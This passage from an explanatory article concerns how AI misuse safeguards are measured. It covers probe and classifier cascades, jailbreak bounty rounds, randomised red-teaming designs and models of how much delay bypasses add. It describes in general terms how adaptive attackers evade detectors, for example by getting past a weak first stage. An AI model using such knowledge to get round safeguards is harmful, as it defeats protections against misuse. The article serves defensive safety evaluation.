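The models and test conditions also changed between rounds. The four systems protected Claude Sonnet 3.7, Opus 4, Opus 4 again and Sonnet 4.5. Cunningham and colleagues doubt that the difference between the first two models mattered much, because earlier work had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Before the third round, they also replaced four of the eight questions, raised the maximum reward to $35,000, and stopped charging queries against participants' credits. That last change alone could lower the number of vulnerabilities per query, if participants sent more speculative queries. Both cascades were tested under the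 new rules, so comparing them isolates the probe best, but that comparison includes only six vulnerabilities.

The time red-teamers needed to find attacks is also inconclusive. The paper notes that the version with the probe had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. But a minimum tends to be higher when there are fewer discoveries, and the average for the cascade without the probe was 33 hours. No participant found an attack that got either cascade to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the bounty programme did find such universal attacks on the cascade without the probe, using automated tools and substantial effort, so a round of red-teaming that finds none is only modest reassurance.

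The earlier test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges gives much stronger statistical evidence that adding the probe to a text classifier improves detection, but nobody in that test was trying to evade the combined detector.

### How much attackers can undo

Google's results show that a detector's advantage can reverse on new attacks. On a collection of known attacks, the probe selected by Kramár and colleagues missed 2.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.7%. On new attacks that another model wrote for the test, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. The comparison did not match the two detectors' false-positive rates. The new attacks were also not adapted to either detector, so a real attacker might evade the detectors more often. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", and cite research arguing that a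 significant reduction may be impossible.

Cunningham and colleagues gave a similar warning in their earlier study of detectors that use little compute. The attacks they used came from red-teamers who had never faced those detectors. The researchers thought probes might do relatively worse under direct attack, partly because a probe is built into the model that the attacker is trying to manipulate. They also worried about cascades, because an attack that the first stage clears never reaches the stronger detector.

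How much an operator can lose therefore depends on how the detectors are combined. The table uses the running example and assumes that attackers learn to defeat the added detector completely while the primary detector works as well as before.

| Arrangement | False alarms | Attacks caught at first | Attacks caught once the addition fails | Primary detector alone, same false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
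| Case B, either flags | 1,400 | 960 | 900 | 925 |
| Case B, either flags, with the primary detector's threshold raised | 1,000 | 944 | 860 | 900 |
| Weak first stage in front of the primary detector | 1,000 | 916 | 0 | 900 |

With the either-flags rule, the operator misses at most 40 more attacks than with the primary detector alone. At 1,400 false alarms, the signal remains the better choice until attackers cut its conditional recall from 60% to 25%. The cascade's advantage is much more fragile and disappears if attackers get 16 more attacks past the first stage.

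Anthropic's production cascade uses the probe as its first stage, so the cascade's robustness depends heavily on how the probe performs under direct attack. A small adaptive test of the cascade is therefore useful, though it can't show how much the probe adds.

### Randomly assigning red-teamers

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many comparisons of attack success rates are like comparing three-year survival on an old treatment with two-year survival on a new one. Rates are comparable only if they refer to the same goals, definition of success and conditions. Replacing half the target questions between rounds changes the goals, so the rates from those rounds are not comparable.

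Even the wording of the instructions can affect how often attacks succeed. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) varied only the instructions across 22,500 attacks, keeping the attacking model and its method fixed. Instructions that named the harm very broadly or very precisely produced more successes than those in between. Success rates were also higher for instructions that included examples and lower for those that defined the harm explicitly. The attackers were AI models, and people may respond differently. But Anthropic began giving its red-teamers sample questions and scoring criteria in the third round, and how much that changed the results is unknown.

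The developer can address this by running the systems side by side and randomly assigning red-teamers to them. Everyone gets the same model, questions, instructions, rewards and time, and every system has the same false-positive budget. One group faces the primary detector with the new signal, and another faces the primary detector alone, with its threshold lowered to use the full budget. A third group could face the second-copy control. The developer should assign people rather than queries, because someone who learns to beat one system will use that knowledge against the next.

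In the OpenAI experiment, Zaremba's team randomised the order of the settings and concealed them from the red-teamers, to keep their effort even across settings. But real attackers may know about the signal. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) recommend giving red-teamers at least as much information as attackers would have. A developer can do this and still keep effort even by describing all the systems to every red-teamer without revealing which one each person faces. Clymer and colleagues also advise paying red-teamers for success and excluding anyone with shares in the company, who would gain if the safeguards appeared to work.

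Such a trial needs more people than most developers are used to recruiting. If 30% of red-teamers would beat the primary detector in the time allowed and 15% would beat it with the signal added, the developer would need about 120 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. AI attackers are easier to get in large numbers, and 190 of the 228 red-teaming exercises and methods that Feffer and colleagues reviewed were automated. But the result would apply only to AI attackers, so the developer would still want a smaller human trial.

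### When the signal only raises attackers' costs

A new signal can still be useful if attackers are able to evade it, because some may give up if an attack takes longer. How much it helps depends on how much time it adds and how patient the attackers are.

Clymer and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Each red-teamer works through a set of harmful requests, and the developer plots the number fulfilled against the time spent getting past the safeguards. A model then converts the extra time into a change in risk. If a harmful project needs r answers from the AI, and someone with an unrestricted model could use Q answers a week, then

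time needed with safeguards = r/Q + E(r)

where E(r) is the time it takes to get past the safeguards for all r requests. The developer compares the total with an estimate of how long people would be willing to spend.

Suppose a project takes ten weeks with an unrestricted model, and the share of would-be attackers willing to spend at least t weeks on it is e^(−t/10). The primary detector adds two weeks, and the new signal raises the delay to six. The share who persist falls from e^(−1.2), or 30%, to e^(−1.6), or 20%. A third fewer people finish, even though everyone who persists still succeeds. If the delay instead rose from two working hours to six, the same threefold increase would deter only about 1% of those who would otherwise have finished. A developer should therefore report the time added as well as the ratio of the two delays.

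Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters. The model suits harms that take weeks of work with the AI, but they don't settle how to handle harms that need only a few requests. It can also overestimate deterrence when attackers share methods, because one person may spend weeks finding a method that the next can get without that work. They therefore propose letting red-teamers search the internet for methods and buy them, as an attacker could.

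The measurement also has to include the time spent by red-teamers who fail. The one red-teamer who succeeded against Anthropic's cascade with the probe reported 30 hours of work, but all the participants together spent about 1,736 hours. If discoveries occur at a constant rate, the 95% interval for the total effort per high-risk vulnerability runs from about 310 to 69,000 hours. Developers can use survival analysis to count red-teamers who run out of time as not having succeeded yet, as medical researchers do with patients who are still alive at the end of a study. Account bans also take up attackers' time, so Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving red-teamers' accounts open and adding the estimated time to replace each account the system would have banned.

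Attackers may also get worse answers. Cunningham's team found that two attacks that had worked against the oldest classifiers reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions from 74.2% to 49% and 32.3%. A signal that leaves attackers with only the methods that worsen answers more has some value even if their success rate doesn't change. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report both how easily people can bypass their safeguards and how well the model performs when they do.

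### Repeating the test after release

Attackers keep learning after a signal is deployed, and they far outnumber red-teamers. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (2025) asks developers to state what their safeguards must achieve and against whom, describe the safeguards, gather evidence that they work, and plan regular reassessments. Developers then decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The document accepts both static tests and red-teaming as evidence, and recommends that outside organisations gather or check this evidence.

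Clymer and colleagues propose continuing red-teaming throughout deployment, possibly through a bounty programme. In one of their simulations, a method that defeats every safeguard appears without warning, and the risk takes three months to exceed the acceptable limit. A developer who could respond within one month would therefore have time to repair the safeguards or restrict access. The three months depend on the simulation's assumptions, and a one-month response would be too slow for a harm that takes only days.

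These proposals mainly address whether the safeguards as a whole are good enough. To learn whether one signal still contributes, an operator also needs a comparison group in every round, with some red-teamers facing the primary detector alone at the same false-positive budget. Without it, a rise in successful attacks could mean that attackers have learned to defeat the signal or that they have become better at defeating the safeguards in general.
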